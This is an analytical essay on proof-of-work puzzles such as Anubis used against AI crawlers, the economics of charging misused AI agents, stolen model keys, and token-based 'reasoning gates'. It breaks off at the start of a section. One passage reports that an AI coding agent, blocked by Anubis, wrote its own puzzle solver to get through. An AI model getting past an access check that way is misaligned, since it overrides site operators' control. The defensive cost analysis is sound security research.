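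A crawler can avoid the puzzle by giving its real name, but a site can then easily block it by that name. In August 2026 a crawler called Lightpanda reached the Haskell compiler project's site without a puzzle, because Anubis's list of known bots spelled the name "LightPanda". Magnus Viernickel, who looks after the site, found that the crawler had used 1.4 million internet addresses in about a day, but it was easy to ban once he had noticed the name.

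The puzzle works like a Hashcash stamp, except that the server supplies the text and the hash function is SHA-256. Anubis counts zeros in hexadecimal digits, which are four bits each, so a puzzle requiring d zeros takes 16^d hashes on average. Iaso's first release required five zeros. Later versions lowered the default to four, which takes an average of 65,536 hashes, half as many as the 17-bit stamp in Back's 1997 demonstration.

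A browser that solves the puzzle gets a cookie, signed by the server, that lets it skip further puzzles for a week.

Since June 2025, Anubis has also been able to score visitors by how suspicious they look. *Anubis v1.20.0 is now available!* (Iaso, 2025) describes standard rules that give an ordinary browser a puzzle with two zeros, or 256 hashes, and reserve four zeros for very suspicious visitors. Sites that have not set up the scores still use the old default.

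### The first results

Early reports were very good. In March 2025, Slashdot reported that only about 3.2% of requests to GNOME's code-hosting site had passed the puzzle. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who runs the Linux kernel project's servers, announced on 2 April 2025 that he was "sad to say" the project would use puzzles too, because every other option was worse. The puzzles went live the next day on git.kernel.org, where people browse the kernel's source code, and on the mailing-list archive. About a week later, Ryabitsev said they had "dramatically" reduced the load.

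Duke University Libraries' catalogue normally receives about one request a second from people using it. When crawlers made it unavailable, it was receiving more than 40 a second. The libraries began using Anubis in June 2025 and noticed that their sites responded much faster, although they do not say by how much.

The Finnish journal platform Journal.fi provides a longer record. In a forum discussion of *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, a member of its team wrote that a few months of Anubis had cut traffic by 60–70%, with no reports of real visitors being blocked. That is encouraging, but readers who cannot open an article may leave without telling anyone. The drop in traffic also caused a problem for some journals, which have to report their visitor numbers to funders.

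The most detailed figures come from *Anubis* (Tumbleson, 2026), which describes a small statistics site that Tumbleson runs for the video game Halo Infinite, which had about 2,000 players a day. Traffic to the site rose from 50,000 requests a day to more than 4 million. In roughly the first six hours, the Anubis software issued about 455,000 puzzles, and visitors solved 1,479 of them (0.3%). Those who solved one waited 367 milliseconds on average, and the load on the server almost disappeared.

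These pass rates exaggerate the share of traffic that comes from bots. A person who solves one puzzle can then open many pages without solving another, while a crawler that ignores the puzzle gets a new one with every request. Still, the servers' load fell, so most of the requests that Anubis turned away must have been a burden on them.

### Six minutes for a week's access to every site

Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher, ran into Anubis when he tried to read the kernel's mailing list without a desktop browser. Ormandy, in *Anubis*, a post from August 2025, calculated what the puzzles would cost a crawler. He did not know how many sites used Anubis, so he assumed one for each of the 11,508 people who had given the project a star on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A crawler needs one pass per site per week. The smallest cloud machine that Google offers for free computed about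 2^21, or 2.1 million, hashes a second, so all the passes would take

11,508 × 65,536 / 2,097,152 ≈ 360 seconds

That is six minutes of computing a week on a free machine. Ormandy estimated that the bill would not reach one cent a month until several million sites used Anubis. He also wrote a short program that solved a real puzzle from the kernel's site in 17 milliseconds. When he submitted the same solution the next day, he got a second pass. Iaso fixed that mistake within minutes of hearing about it.

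The estimate assumes that a crawler keeps its pass and uses it for the whole site, but many crawlers change their internet address every few requests. In an online discussion of Ormandy's post, Symbiote, who runs a website, described serving over a million requests to more than 500,000 addresses. Another reader, NobodyNada, replied that such a crawler would need 500,000 passes instead of one. Computing them on Ormandy's machine would take 4.3 hours and cost about 10 cents at ordinary cloud prices.

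The pattern seems similar at kernel.org. Ryabitsev found in the site's logs that a crawler's address makes three to five requests on average and then never appears again. If each address needs its own pass, the crawler has to solve one puzzle for every three to five pages.

The worst case for the crawler is a new puzzle for every page. Ormandy's machine solves 32 puzzles a second, so a million pages would take it 8.7 hours and cost about 20 cents. That is a million times as much computing for one site as in Ormandy's estimate, but it costs only 0.00002 cents a page. Some sites already come close to this rule with SJTUG's *Cerberus*, a similar tool that makes visitors solve a new puzzle every few requests.

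### Browsers are slower than crawlers

A person's browser solves the puzzle in JavaScript, the language of programs embedded in web pages. A crawler's operator can use a native program, which runs directly on the processor and is much faster. Zakaria, in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, a post from July 2026, assumes about 50 million hashes a second for native code and 0.5 million for a browser. At difficulty 4 the native program then needs about 1.3 milliseconds and the browser about 130. The table extends these rough estimates to other difficulties:

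| Zeros | Average hashes | Native program | Browser | A million puzzles, native program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 0.005 milliseconds | 0.5 milliseconds | 5 seconds |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1.3 milliseconds | 130 milliseconds | 22 minutes |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 21 milliseconds | 2.1 seconds | 5.8 hours |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 0.34 seconds | 34 seconds | 93 hours |

At difficulty 6, a person would wait 34 seconds on average, and one in twenty would wait more than 100 seconds. If the site required a puzzle for every page, someone reading twenty pages would wait 11 minutes in total. A crawler could solve a million of the same puzzles for around $2 at the cloud prices that NobodyNada used.

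The gap is not always a hundredfold. Ormandy's free machine was only about four times as fast as Zakaria's browser, and Iaso has planned a more efficient browser version of the puzzle. But closing the gap would not help much. At browser speed, a difficulty 5 puzzle would take a crawler 2.1 seconds on one processor core, which would cost about a thousandth of a cent. People notice a two-second delay, but a crawler, like a spammer, does not need any single answer quickly.

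### Why it worked anyway

If the puzzle takes so little computation, that work cannot explain why the crawlers left GNOME's and Tumbleson's sites. Anubis also makes every visitor run modern JavaScript, store a cookie and send it back. Browsers do this automatically, but many crawlers only download the text of a page, so they would fail however easy the calculation was.

In the original announcement of Anubis, Iaso wrote that the most common crawlers cannot run JavaScript, and that those that can run it usually lack the newer features Anubis needs. Anubis lets in any crawler that solves the puzzle, because by then it is "functionally a browser". In a later post for Tigris Data, Iaso described Anubis as a check that visitors who claim to be browsers behave like browsers.

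Tumbleson's figures are good evidence that the browser check, rather than the puzzle's difficulty, stopped the crawlers. The settings file set the difficulty at four zeros, but the log shows that Anubis was scoring visitors by suspicion and put nearly all of those it challenged in the group that gets two zeros under the standard rules. If the site used those rules, the puzzle took a browser about half a millisecond. Even with four zeros, it would have taken only an eighth of a second. No crawler that could solve such a puzzle would have given up 99.7% of the pages to save so little computing time.

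Anubis also has a check that requires no calculation. It tells the browser to reload the page after a moment, using an old web feature that doesn't need JavaScript. In June 2025, Iaso wrote that the check had worked in every browser tested, and planned to make it the default for browsers if it did not make too many mistakes. So Iaso was prepared to drop the puzzle for most visitors and test only whether they behaved like browsers.

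A browser check can also force a crawler to run a full browser for every page, which takes far more memory and processor time than downloading text. But this extra work doesn't depend on the number of zeros the puzzle requires, and the crawler's operator can avoid it by writing a small solver. When Anubis blocked the AI coding agent that Zakaria was using to read a kernel mailing-list thread, the agent wrote a solver by itself.

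Operators could best separate the two effects by randomly giving visitors puzzles of different difficulty and comparing how many crawlers got through at each level. None of these operators reports doing this.

Defenders of Anubis mostly argue that it buys time. In *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, a post to a software mailing list, Brucker (2025) agreed that it was an arms race and expected crawlers to start solving the puzzles once enough sites used them. For now, though, Anubis was easy to install and took a lot of load off the server. In a discussion of Ormandy's post, *Why are anime catgirls blocking my access to the Linux kernel?*, one programmer argued that the people who write crawlers for many AI companies would struggle to make them solve even a trivial puzzle. Few sites used Anubis yet, so crawlers could also find plenty of pages elsewhere, but this advantage shrinks as more sites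 install it.

### Crawlers start solving the puzzles

In August 2025, Codeberg, a non-profit host for source code, found that crawlers had learned to solve Anubis's puzzles and were slowing the site down badly, according to its report, which Pro relays in *Codeberg*. Codeberg had already blocked many of the crawlers' addresses, but a configuration mistake kept the blocks from applying to pages behind Anubis. Correcting the mistake stopped that wave because those crawlers came from known data centres. The blocks would not have stopped a crawler that changes its address every few requests.

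The relief lasted longer at kernel.org. In autumn 2025, Ryabitsev caught a group of crawlers posing as b4, a program that kernel developers use to fetch mail. He could recognise and ban them because the real b4 behaves differently. He also raised the puzzle difficulty from 4 to 5. On 5 August 2026, he wrote that he had evidence of bots solving puzzles at difficulty 5, and that difficulty 6 made the site usable "only to extremely patient people".

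He joked that a hijacked television might catch fire if it had to solve a difficulty 6 puzzle. Readers doubted that the televisions were solving the puzzles. Many crawlers send their requests through "residential proxies", devices in people's homes that pass on traffic for somebody else, often without the owner's knowledge. The crawler itself probably runs on a server that can solve the puzzles, so the weak processors in the homes would not limit it.

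On 28 August, Ryabitsev reported about 40,000 requests a minute to git.kernel.org. Anubis and an analysis of the requests together filtered out about 45%. By his "guesstimate", bots were still making about 7 million requests a day, and they now looked and acted just like real browsers.

The next day Ryabitsev published a fuller account in a blog post, *Creepy Crawlies*. He reported about 6 million requests a day for individual commit pages, each of which shows one change to the source code. Anubis stopped about two-thirds of these, according to Borisov's summary in *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests*. Pinggy's *AI Crawlers Now Cost More CPU Than All Your Real Traffic Combined* (2026) adds that the senders of the other third solved the puzzle, and only about 2% of all the requests came from people.

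About 2 million commit pages a day got past Anubis, compared with the 7 million bot requests of the day before. The processor time supports the lower number for commit pages. According to It's FOSS's *AI Crawlers Are Bleeding The Linux Kernel Repo's Compute Power*, sending all 1.48 million commits of the main kernel repository as web pages takes 280 hours of processor time, or 0.68 seconds a page. Crawlers kept 14 to 16 of the project's 90 cores busy, which is enough for 1.8 to 2 million pages a day. Serving 7 million would have taken about 55 cores. The earlier estimate probably included requests that Anubis had turned away, or pages that took less processor time.

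Ryabitsev, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that the servers spend more processor time on commit pages for crawlers than on all legitimate use combined. Pinggy puts the figures at 14 cores for crawlers, 10 for people and programs that copy whole repositories, and 2.5 for other visitors to the web pages.

By the same figures, a crawler needs little computing to solve the puzzle. The server uses 0.68 seconds of processor time to produce a page. At Zakaria's speeds, a native program solves a difficulty-5 puzzle in 0.021 seconds, about 1/32 of that time. Even if the crawler needed a new puzzle for every page, half of one processor core could solve all 2 million puzzles a day. An ordinary visitor's browser takes 2.1 seconds to solve the same puzzle, three times as long as the server spends on the page. At difficulty 6, the native program would still need only half as much processor time as the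 server.

The crawlers' operators do not seem to care much about cost. Anyone can copy the whole kernel repository with one command, which takes the server about 200 seconds of processor time. Fetching the commits one page at a time, as the crawlers do, takes 5,000 times as much processor time and 1.48 million requests. Operators who overlook a saving that large are unlikely to react to an added cost of a fraction of a cent.

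Anubis was still useful at kernel.org in August 2026. If it stops 4 million requests a day for commit pages, removing it would keep about 32 more cores busy, unless crawlers sent fewer requests once all of them got through. But Ryabitsev no longer expects to solve the problem by making the puzzle harder. He plans to reduce the number of pages that crawlers can request, restrict logged-out visitors' access to the pages that take the most computation, and store copies of old commit pages so the server does not have to produce them for each request.

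### What the puzzles cost visitors

People with a recent computer and an ordinary browser are delayed only briefly. Zakaria estimates that a difficulty-4 puzzle feels like a delay of one to five seconds, including the time to load the puzzle page and then the real one. Difficulty 5 feels like 5 to 15 seconds. Nobody knows how many puzzles people solve, but as an illustration, a million puzzles a day at two seconds each would add up to 23 years of waiting every year.

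The puzzles are harder on older and weaker devices. One of Ryabitsev's readers had a ThinkPad laptop that once took more than three minutes to get into git.kernel.org, with its processor running at over 60 °C. If the puzzle had five zeros, three minutes would be 86 times the average at the browser speed Zakaria assumes. That is too long to be explained by bad luck, so the laptop's browser must have been far slower. Ryabitsev noted that difficulty 5 makes phones "uncomfortably warm".

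The weekly pass eases this for most people, but those who delete their cookies whenever they close the browser have to solve a new puzzle on every visit. A crawler's operator can store passes and reuse them as long as the crawler keeps the same address.

The standard puzzle locks out people who have turned off JavaScript, as well as many text-only browsers, some old browsers that their owners can't update, and programs that collect news feeds. Zakaria also lists screen readers for blind people, although most of these work with an ordinary browser and should pass. Iaso admitted from the start to being unhappy about locking people out.

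Duke's system is more likely to block people who use an older browser, refuse cookies or are away from the university's network. Anyone it blocks can fill in a contact form, and library staff usually respond within five working days.

Useful automated programs get blocked too. Techaro's *Anubis*, the project's home page, describes the tool as "a bit of a nuclear response" and warns that it may block the Internet Archive unless the site's operator makes an exception. At kernel.org, it blocked a program that tests kernel changes and whose user agent truthfully included the word "bot", and Ryabitsev advised removing the word.

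The check that only reloads the page would spare most of these people, since Iaso got it to work even in text browsers. But under the standard rules of June 2025, Anubis uses this check only for visitors who already look fairly trustworthy, and still gives the puzzle to an ordinary browser on its first visit.

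## How large a charge would deter people who misuse AI agents?

The crawlers at kernel.org kept fetching pages even when the puzzles got harder, because each solution cost them almost nothing. Someone using AI agents to send fraudulent messages or break into networks also has to pay for the model, but may earn far more per action than a crawler's operator does. A charge that stops one kind of misuse may therefore be much too small to stop another.

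### When misuse pays

Take an operator who runs agents purely for profit. Each action is worth taking if

v > m + c + qF

Here v is what the action earns on average, m is the cost of running the model, c is the puzzle charge, q is the chance of a penalty and F is its size. Failures count towards v, so if one message in 10,000 earns $50, v is half a cent. Without the puzzle, the operator's margin is v − m − qF, and a charge deters only if it exceeds that margin:

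c > v − m − qF

The penalty can be the loss of an account instead of a fine. If accounts cost $1 each and a website bans them after an average of 100 posts, then q is 1/100, F is $1, and the operator loses an average of one cent per post.

The rule does not depend on the number of actions. An operator who makes a tenth of a cent per post after paying the charge still earns $1,000 from a million posts, however large the total bill for puzzles.

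A charge can also exceed the average margin without stopping the operator. Suppose half the addresses on a list are worth 0.1 cents each and the other half 0.5 cents, for an average of 0.3 cents. A charge of 0.4 cents would make mailing the whole list unprofitable, but an operator who can tell the two halves apart will mail only the more valuable half and earn 0.1 cents a message, ignoring other costs.

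### What a puzzle costs next to a model

Amazon rents out processor time for about 4 cents an hour. AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing* lists that price for extra time on a small machine, and Holori's *AWS c8g.xlarge Price* gives almost the same figure per processor for a larger one in June 2026. Spare capacity, which Amazon can take back at short notice, cost about 1.6 cents an hour.

At 4 cents an hour for processor time, a one-second puzzle costs about a thousandth of a cent. Laurie and Clayton's 43-second email puzzle costs 0.048 cents, and their 346-second puzzle costs 0.38 cents. A puzzle would have to run for 15 minutes to cost one cent.

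Model companies charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually a short word or part of one. Input is everything the model reads, and output is what it writes, including its reasoning. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists OpenAI's best model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The mid-range GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much, according to the same site's *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed*. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) lists the small model GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens.

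The table assumes that an agent reads 10,000 tokens and writes 500 to carry out one action:

| Model | Model cost of one action | Processor time for the same money | Added by a 43-second puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 10 cents | 2.5 hours | 0.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.5 cents | 38 minutes | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.125 cents | 1.9 minutes | 38% |

Even the email puzzle adds almost nothing to the bill of an operator who needs a strong model, but it matters more to one who can use Luna.

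The percentages would be higher for an agent that rereads mostly the same text at every step, because OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal price for input it has stored from an earlier request. If 9,000 of the 10,000 tokens were stored, an action with Astra or Sol would cost about a third as much.

The charges would be lower if the operator found a cheaper way to solve the puzzle. Four cents an hour is a reasonable estimate for puzzles that run best on ordinary processors, such as RandomX or Tor's Equi-X. For plain hashing, a graphics card does the same work at roughly a hundredth of the cost. And if one solution earns an access pass that covers 1,000 actions, the charge per action falls a thousandfold.

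### Five kinds of misuse, from the thinnest margin to the widest

The following examples use real model prices and a measured cost for network intrusion. The other figures, including all the earnings, are assumptions.

Mass posting has the thinnest profit margin. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 tokens and writes a 300-token post, which costs 0.025 cents with Luna. A million such posts cost $250, five times what spammers usually charged for a million emails in 2004. At that old price, a spammer would lose money by having a model write each message separately. If a post earns 0.05 cents, the profit is 0.025 cents, and a 23-second puzzle would eliminate it.

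Scraping can mean downloading pages in bulk, or having an agent read each page and extract something from it. An agent that reads 5,000 tokens with Luna and writes 200 spends 0.06 cents a page. If the extracted data is worth 0.1 cents, a 36-second puzzle would cost the remaining 0.04 cents and eliminate the profit. A crawler that only downloads the page doesn't pay for a model, so the puzzle would have to take 90 seconds to do the same.

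Opening a fake account takes more steps. If it takes 20 steps, each using 5,000 input and 200 output tokens, running Luna costs 1.2 cents. If the account is worth 5 cents to whoever uses it, the puzzle has to take 57 minutes to cancel the profit.

Personalised fraud pays better because each success is worth a lot. Suppose an agent uses Sol to read 20,000 tokens about a person and write a convincing 1,000-token message, at a total cost of 5 cents. If one recipient in 2,000 loses $500, the average message earns 25 cents, and it would take a five-hour puzzle to cancel the 20-cent profit. If only one in 20,000 fell for it, the average message would earn 2.5 cents, less than the cost of using Sol. The fraud would still be profitable with Luna, but a 34-minute puzzle would cancel that profit.

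The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured the cost of using AI to break into a network. It built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run cost about $50. These costs are for a model with its cyber safeguards disabled, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. The test doesn't show how much a real break-in would earn.

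Suppose that access to a real network is worth $1,000, and that breaking in costs the same $168 and takes 10,000 requests to machines that could demand a puzzle. The attacker would make $832, or 8.3 cents per request, so each puzzle would have to take about two hours to cancel the profit. A 43-second puzzle would add $4.80 to the attacker's costs. It would also add five days of processor time, but an attacker with 100 processors could finish that in 72 minutes.

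| Misuse | Earns (assumed) | Model cost | Margin | Puzzle that cancels the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass posting | 0.05 cents a post | 0.025 cents | 0.025 cents | 23 seconds |
| Scraping with an agent | 0.1 cents a page | 0.06 cents | 0.04 cents | 36 seconds |
| Fake accounts | 5 cents an account | 1.2 cents | 3.8 cents | 57 minutes |
| Personalised fraud | 25 cents a message | 5 cents | 20 cents | 5 hours |
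| Network intrusion | $1,000 a network | $168 | $832 | 2.1 hours for each of 10,000 requests |

Expensive misuse is not always very profitable. If only one intrusion in five succeeded, an attempt would earn $200 on average and the profit would shrink to $32. A puzzle of just under five minutes per request would then be enough to deter the attacker. But no company would make its employees' computers work for five minutes every time someone opened a file on a server, and the attacker could respond by choosing richer victims.

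### Honest agents are busy too

Even in 2004, when spammers' machines sent far more mail than honest senders' machines, Laurie and Clayton found a headroom of only 8 for machines that spammers bought and 4 for ones they stole.

An honest person's AI agent may make as many requests as a spammer's program. Planning a trip or checking a long list of references may require it to fetch hundreds of pages in an afternoon. If the average honest user's agent takes 2,000 actions a day, a 43-second puzzle for each action would occupy one processor all day, so the headroom would be 1. A service that runs agents for a million customers would look even more like an attacker, because all its requests come from the same data centres.

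With n honest actions a day, the longest puzzle that leaves a headroom of 8 takes 86,400/(8 × n) seconds. For 2,000 actions, that puzzle takes 5.4 seconds and costs 0.006 cents. This standard is generous, because Laurie and Clayton considered a headroom of 8 far too low.

But honest agents don't do everything thousands of times a day. Few people need a new account every day, for example. A website could therefore set a different difficulty for each kind of action. The next table compares the longest tolerable puzzle with the one needed to stop the misuse, using assumed numbers of honest actions:

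| Action | Honest actions a day (assumed) | Longest puzzle with a headroom of 8 | Puzzle needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | 1 | 3 hours | 57 minutes |
| Posting | 50 | 3.6 minutes | 23 seconds |
| Writing to a stranger | 10 | 18 minutes | 5 hours |
| Fetching a page | 2,000 | 5.4 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Sending a request inside a company network | 2,000 | 5.4 seconds | 2.1 hours |

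On these assumptions, a tolerable puzzle could stop the fake accounts and the mass posting, but not the scraping, the fraud or the intrusion. The result for posting holds only if people don't hand much of their posting over to agents. If the average honest agent posted more than 480 times a day, a 23-second puzzle would leave a headroom below 8.

The account puzzle would also frustrate ordinary users, who would have to wait 57 minutes for a new account, and possibly much longer on a phone, but the delay wouldn't bother an operator who opens 10,000 accounts.

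Headroom measures what one machine can do, but an honest user could rent more machines. For an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day, the 43-second puzzles would cost 96 cents a day. Sol itself would cost $50 a day, at 2.5 cents an action. A company that already pays that much for the model could easily afford the puzzles.

A fraudster could also afford the charge. When honest and abusive agents take the same number of actions, a charge deters the actions worth least to the people running the agents. As the charge rises, a volunteer whose agent checks thousands of Wikipedia links without pay would stop before a fraudster who earns 25 cents per message.

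People made the same objection in July 2026, when felixdoerp's *Show HN* post presented an email service that makes strangers solve a CAPTCHA or pay before their message reaches the inbox. One reader, account42, thought that people who write to help or just to be friendly would give up long before a dedicated spammer. Another, ralferoo, reported that 80% of the paper mail they receive is junk, although second-class postage in Britain is 91 pence. That figure comes from one person, and bulk mailers pay less than the full price. A third reader replied that higher postage for junk mail would reduce it considerably, though not to zero. Both can be right under the rule, because postage stops only the mailings whose margin is below the price of a stamp.

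### Falling model prices

A puzzle that deters an operator today may be too easy after the next price cut. Franzen reports that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol cost at most half as much as their predecessors. At twice Luna's price, the 300-token post in the example would cost 0.05 cents to write, exactly what it earns, so an operator would have no reason to post it. At Luna's actual price, the post makes a profit, and a website would have to add the 23-second puzzle to offset the price cut.

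Price cuts for stronger models are small in percentage terms but large compared with the cost of any puzzle. OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so GPT-6.2 Astra is 20% cheaper. An action with 10,000 input and 500 output tokens now costs 10 cents instead of 12.5. A puzzle would have to take 38 minutes to cancel that saving.

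Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same job, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports for demanding tasks. In AISI's test, the median cost of breaking into the network fell 61%, from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with its successor. The lower token price alone would have reduced it to about $343. The attacker saves $261, which would pay for about 6,500 hours of puzzle solving.

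Processor time has not become cheaper in the same way. *Grand prix* (Sayer, 2026) reports that the French cloud company OVHcloud raised some prices by as much as 87% because components had become more expensive. If the price of a processor-hour rose from 4 cents to 7.5, the 43-second puzzle would cost 0.09 cents. That would deter slightly more misuse, but honest users who rent processors would pay the same increase.

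As models get cheaper, the puzzle becomes a larger share of the operator's costs. A website can set the difficulty of its puzzle, though it has no influence over what OpenAI charges. If writing a post eventually costs almost nothing, the puzzle may be the main expense for somebody who wants to publish a million posts.

### Stolen AI accounts and keys

Some operators already pay nothing for the model because they use somebody else's account. A program normally gets access to a company's model with an API key, a secret code linked to a customer's bill, and anyone who steals the key can run agents at that customer's expense. Security researchers call this LLMjacking.

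In *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, describe several cases of LLMjacking. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and others incurred $1 million in total, according to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026). At AISI's median cost per attempt, $100,000 would pay for almost 600 attempts to break into a network like Zero Energy, although a model's safeguards still apply when someone uses a stolen key.

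Thieves also resell the access. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes Jet Night, a service that offers unlimited use for about $60 a month and that Google believes runs on stolen keys. If the plan really were unlimited and included GPT-6.2 Astra, one agent working around the clock could complete about 46 median-length runs a month, and each would cost the buyer $1.30 instead of $168. Other criminals build the stolen access into their tools. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums.

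Free model access increases small margins by the largest proportion. Without the model cost, the mass poster's margin doubles from 0.025 to 0.05 cents, so the puzzle would have to take 45 seconds instead of 23 to deter them. For the break-in worth $1,000, the margin grows by only a fifth.

The 45-second puzzle for a post and the 75-minute puzzle that an account would now need are both within the tolerable limits in the earlier table. A thief whose stolen key gives access only to a model would still have to find processors to solve a hashing puzzle, because a language model cannot practically compute millions of hashes by writing text.

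Many thieves who steal access to AI models can also steal the processor time needed to solve puzzles. Muncaster explains that they steal credentials for whole cloud accounts as well as model keys, and use some of these accounts to rent graphics processors. At 4 cents an hour, $100,000 of fraudulent charges would buy 2.5 million hours of processor time, enough for 9 billion one-second puzzles. The customer whose account was stolen is billed for the processors as well as the model use.

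Stolen access isn't quite free to use, because the thief could sell it instead. In the rule, m is therefore its price on the criminal market rather than zero. Stolen access also doesn't last, because the account's owner is likely to notice a bill that rises by $100,000 in a day. An operator who needs cheap model access for months has to keep stealing or buying new keys.

### What a small charge could still do

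The best argument for charges is that much abuse makes little profit per action. Spam lasted for decades on profits of a fraction of a cent per message. A charge that reduces mass posting would be worth having even if it didn't stop fraud or network intrusion.

How much abuse a puzzle would prevent depends on how the value of abusive actions varies. If half of the remaining posts become unprofitable each time the cost of a post doubles, a 43-second puzzle would remove about two-thirds of the posts written with Luna, because it raises the cost of each from 0.025 to 0.073 cents. It would remove only 9% of the posts written with Sol, which already cost 0.5 cents each. The puzzle would remove the least profitable posts, which may not be the most harmful.

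A charge would also limit people who aren't trying to make money. Somebody who wants to harass a politician or flood a public consultation has no profit margin to weigh against the charge, but may have a fixed budget. A budget of $100 pays for 400,000 posts written by Luna, or about 137,000 if each post also needs a 43-second puzzle.

*Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that a charge too small to matter to one agent should deter companies and attackers who run agents on a large scale. The argument is convincing when applied to people with a fixed budget, or to attackers who gain nothing from any single request. It is less convincing when applied to people seeking profit, because their income grows along with the total charge.

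They also argue that a charge works without identifying who sent a request. A public website cannot easily make every visitor prove who they are, and an attacker can get round a limit on each account by creating many fake identities (a Sybil attack). Blocking all agents would also shut out the many that work for real users. A charge would still let those agents in, while an attacker with a thousand fake identities would have to solve a thousand puzzles.

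These advantages don't depend on the puzzle being a hash. Kumar and colleagues reject hash puzzles because attackers with graphics cards or botnets can solve them cheaply. They propose making the agent's language model do the work instead, so that the charge is in tokens.

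## Could the charge be paid in model reasoning instead of hashing?

Kumar and colleagues use the term "reasoning gate" for a puzzle that makes an agent's language model use tokens. They say the website must be able to generate each puzzle with little computation and check the answer instantly, while solving it must take many tokens. There must be billions of different puzzles, so nobody can memorise them. Web searches, existing software and low-paid workers must not provide the answer more cheaply, and checking an answer must not expose the server to attack. The site should also be able to adjust the difficulty, and agents that handle only text must be able to attempt the puzzles.

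Most existing tests for language models fail on one of these points. The server would have to run strangers' code to check a programming task. Experts have to write hard science questions by hand, and one well-known test needed nearly 1,000 experts. Ordinary software can solve logic puzzles, and a web search can answer trivia questions.

### One clue for each letter

Kumar and colleagues use word puzzles instead. Each puzzle hides a word, and a language model writes one clue for each letter, drawing on a different field of knowledge where it can. The first letters of the answers spell the word. One of their easy puzzles hides "isles":

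| Field | Clue, shortened | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | Ancient epic about the siege of Troy | Iliad |
| Social science | Layering of social classes | Stratification |
| Mathematics | Simplest geometric figure | Line |
| Social science | Immersive research method of anthropologists | Ethnography |
| Social science | Study of human society | Sociology |

Harder puzzles have longer hidden words and vaguer clues. One clue for "majordomos" describes the central component that directs a computer's operations. "Processor" and "control unit" both fit the clue, but the word needs an M, presumably from "microprocessor". A model has to try several answers and go back when the letters don't spell anything, which uses tokens.

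The site prepares its puzzles in advance:

1. A language model writes sample puzzles, and several weaker and stronger models try to solve them. A puzzle counts as hard if only the strongest models succeed. If a puzzle turns out too easy or too hard for its intended level, the first model has to write another.
2. The model then writes puzzles in bulk, using the graded samples as a guide. It gets randomly chosen words and fields, because it would otherwise keep returning to its favourites.
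3. Another model checks that each puzzle really leads to its answer, and the site stores both.
4. When an agent asks for access, the server sends it a set number of stored puzzles and compares each reply with the stored word. The agent gets in if enough of them match.

### Who got through

Kumar and colleagues tried the puzzles on agents running OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, two 2025 models since superseded. Both agents passed all ten attempts through a web page, taking an average of 4 minutes 50 seconds with o3 and 2 minutes 35 seconds with o3-mini. Both also passed all ten through an interface built for agents, in 17 seconds with o3 and 30 seconds with o3-mini.

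Ten people also tried, without help from a language model. Two passed without internet access, in 11.5 minutes on average, and six passed with it, in 11 minutes. Hiring people is therefore a poor way around the charge, since 11 minutes of work costs 37 cents even at $2 an hour. But an ordinary visitor without an agent would also be stuck, whereas a browser can solve a hash puzzle on its own. Kumar and colleagues suggest that such visitors log in or prove that they are using a genuine device. The site would then need the kind of identity check that a charge was meant to make unnecessary.

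The fastest passes probably used few tokens. *aCAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the writing speed of language models at 50 to 200 tokens a second, so o3 had time for at most about 3,400 tokens in 17 seconds. The puzzles in this trial were probably easy, because o3 and o3-mini solved only about 60% of a set of mixed difficulty.

Still, even 3,400 tokens cost much more than hashing for the same length of time. They would cost 0.17 cents with GPT-6 Luna and 3.4 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol, while 17 seconds of hashing on a rented processor costs 0.02 cents. A site could therefore charge an honest user's agent more without making it wait longer.

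### Nine to one instead of a million to one

Kumar and colleagues measured token use on their hardest puzzles. The model o3-mini used about 4,900 tokens to write the puzzles for one session, and DeepSeek R1 used about 46,000 to solve them, a reported ratio of 9.2. R1 used the most tokens of any model they tested. The average ratio was 6.4 for models that reason at length before answering and 5.2 for models that don't.

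A 20-bit Hashcash stamp takes about a million hashes to make and one to check. Checking a word puzzle takes similarly little computation, since the server only compares two words. But a Hashcash sender builds the puzzle from the recipient's address and the date, without using anyone else's computer, while a site has to run a language model to write each word puzzle. If the site wrote new puzzles each time, an attacker could request them and never answer, using up 4,900 of the site's tokens per session without using any of their own.

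The ratio also counts tokens, whose price depends on the model. Kumar and colleagues chose to count tokens because prices partly reflect AI companies' commercial strategies, but an attacker will compare prices. A site that writes its puzzles with Sol pays 4.9 cents for 4,900 tokens. An attacker who could solve them with Luna would pay 2.3 cents for 46,000 tokens, less than half as much. Nobody has reported whether Luna can solve the hardest puzzles.

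### The cheapest model that can solve it

Kumar and colleagues' own results show how much an attacker could save by choosing the right model. These are the figures for the mixed set, with the average cost of a correct answer worked out from them:

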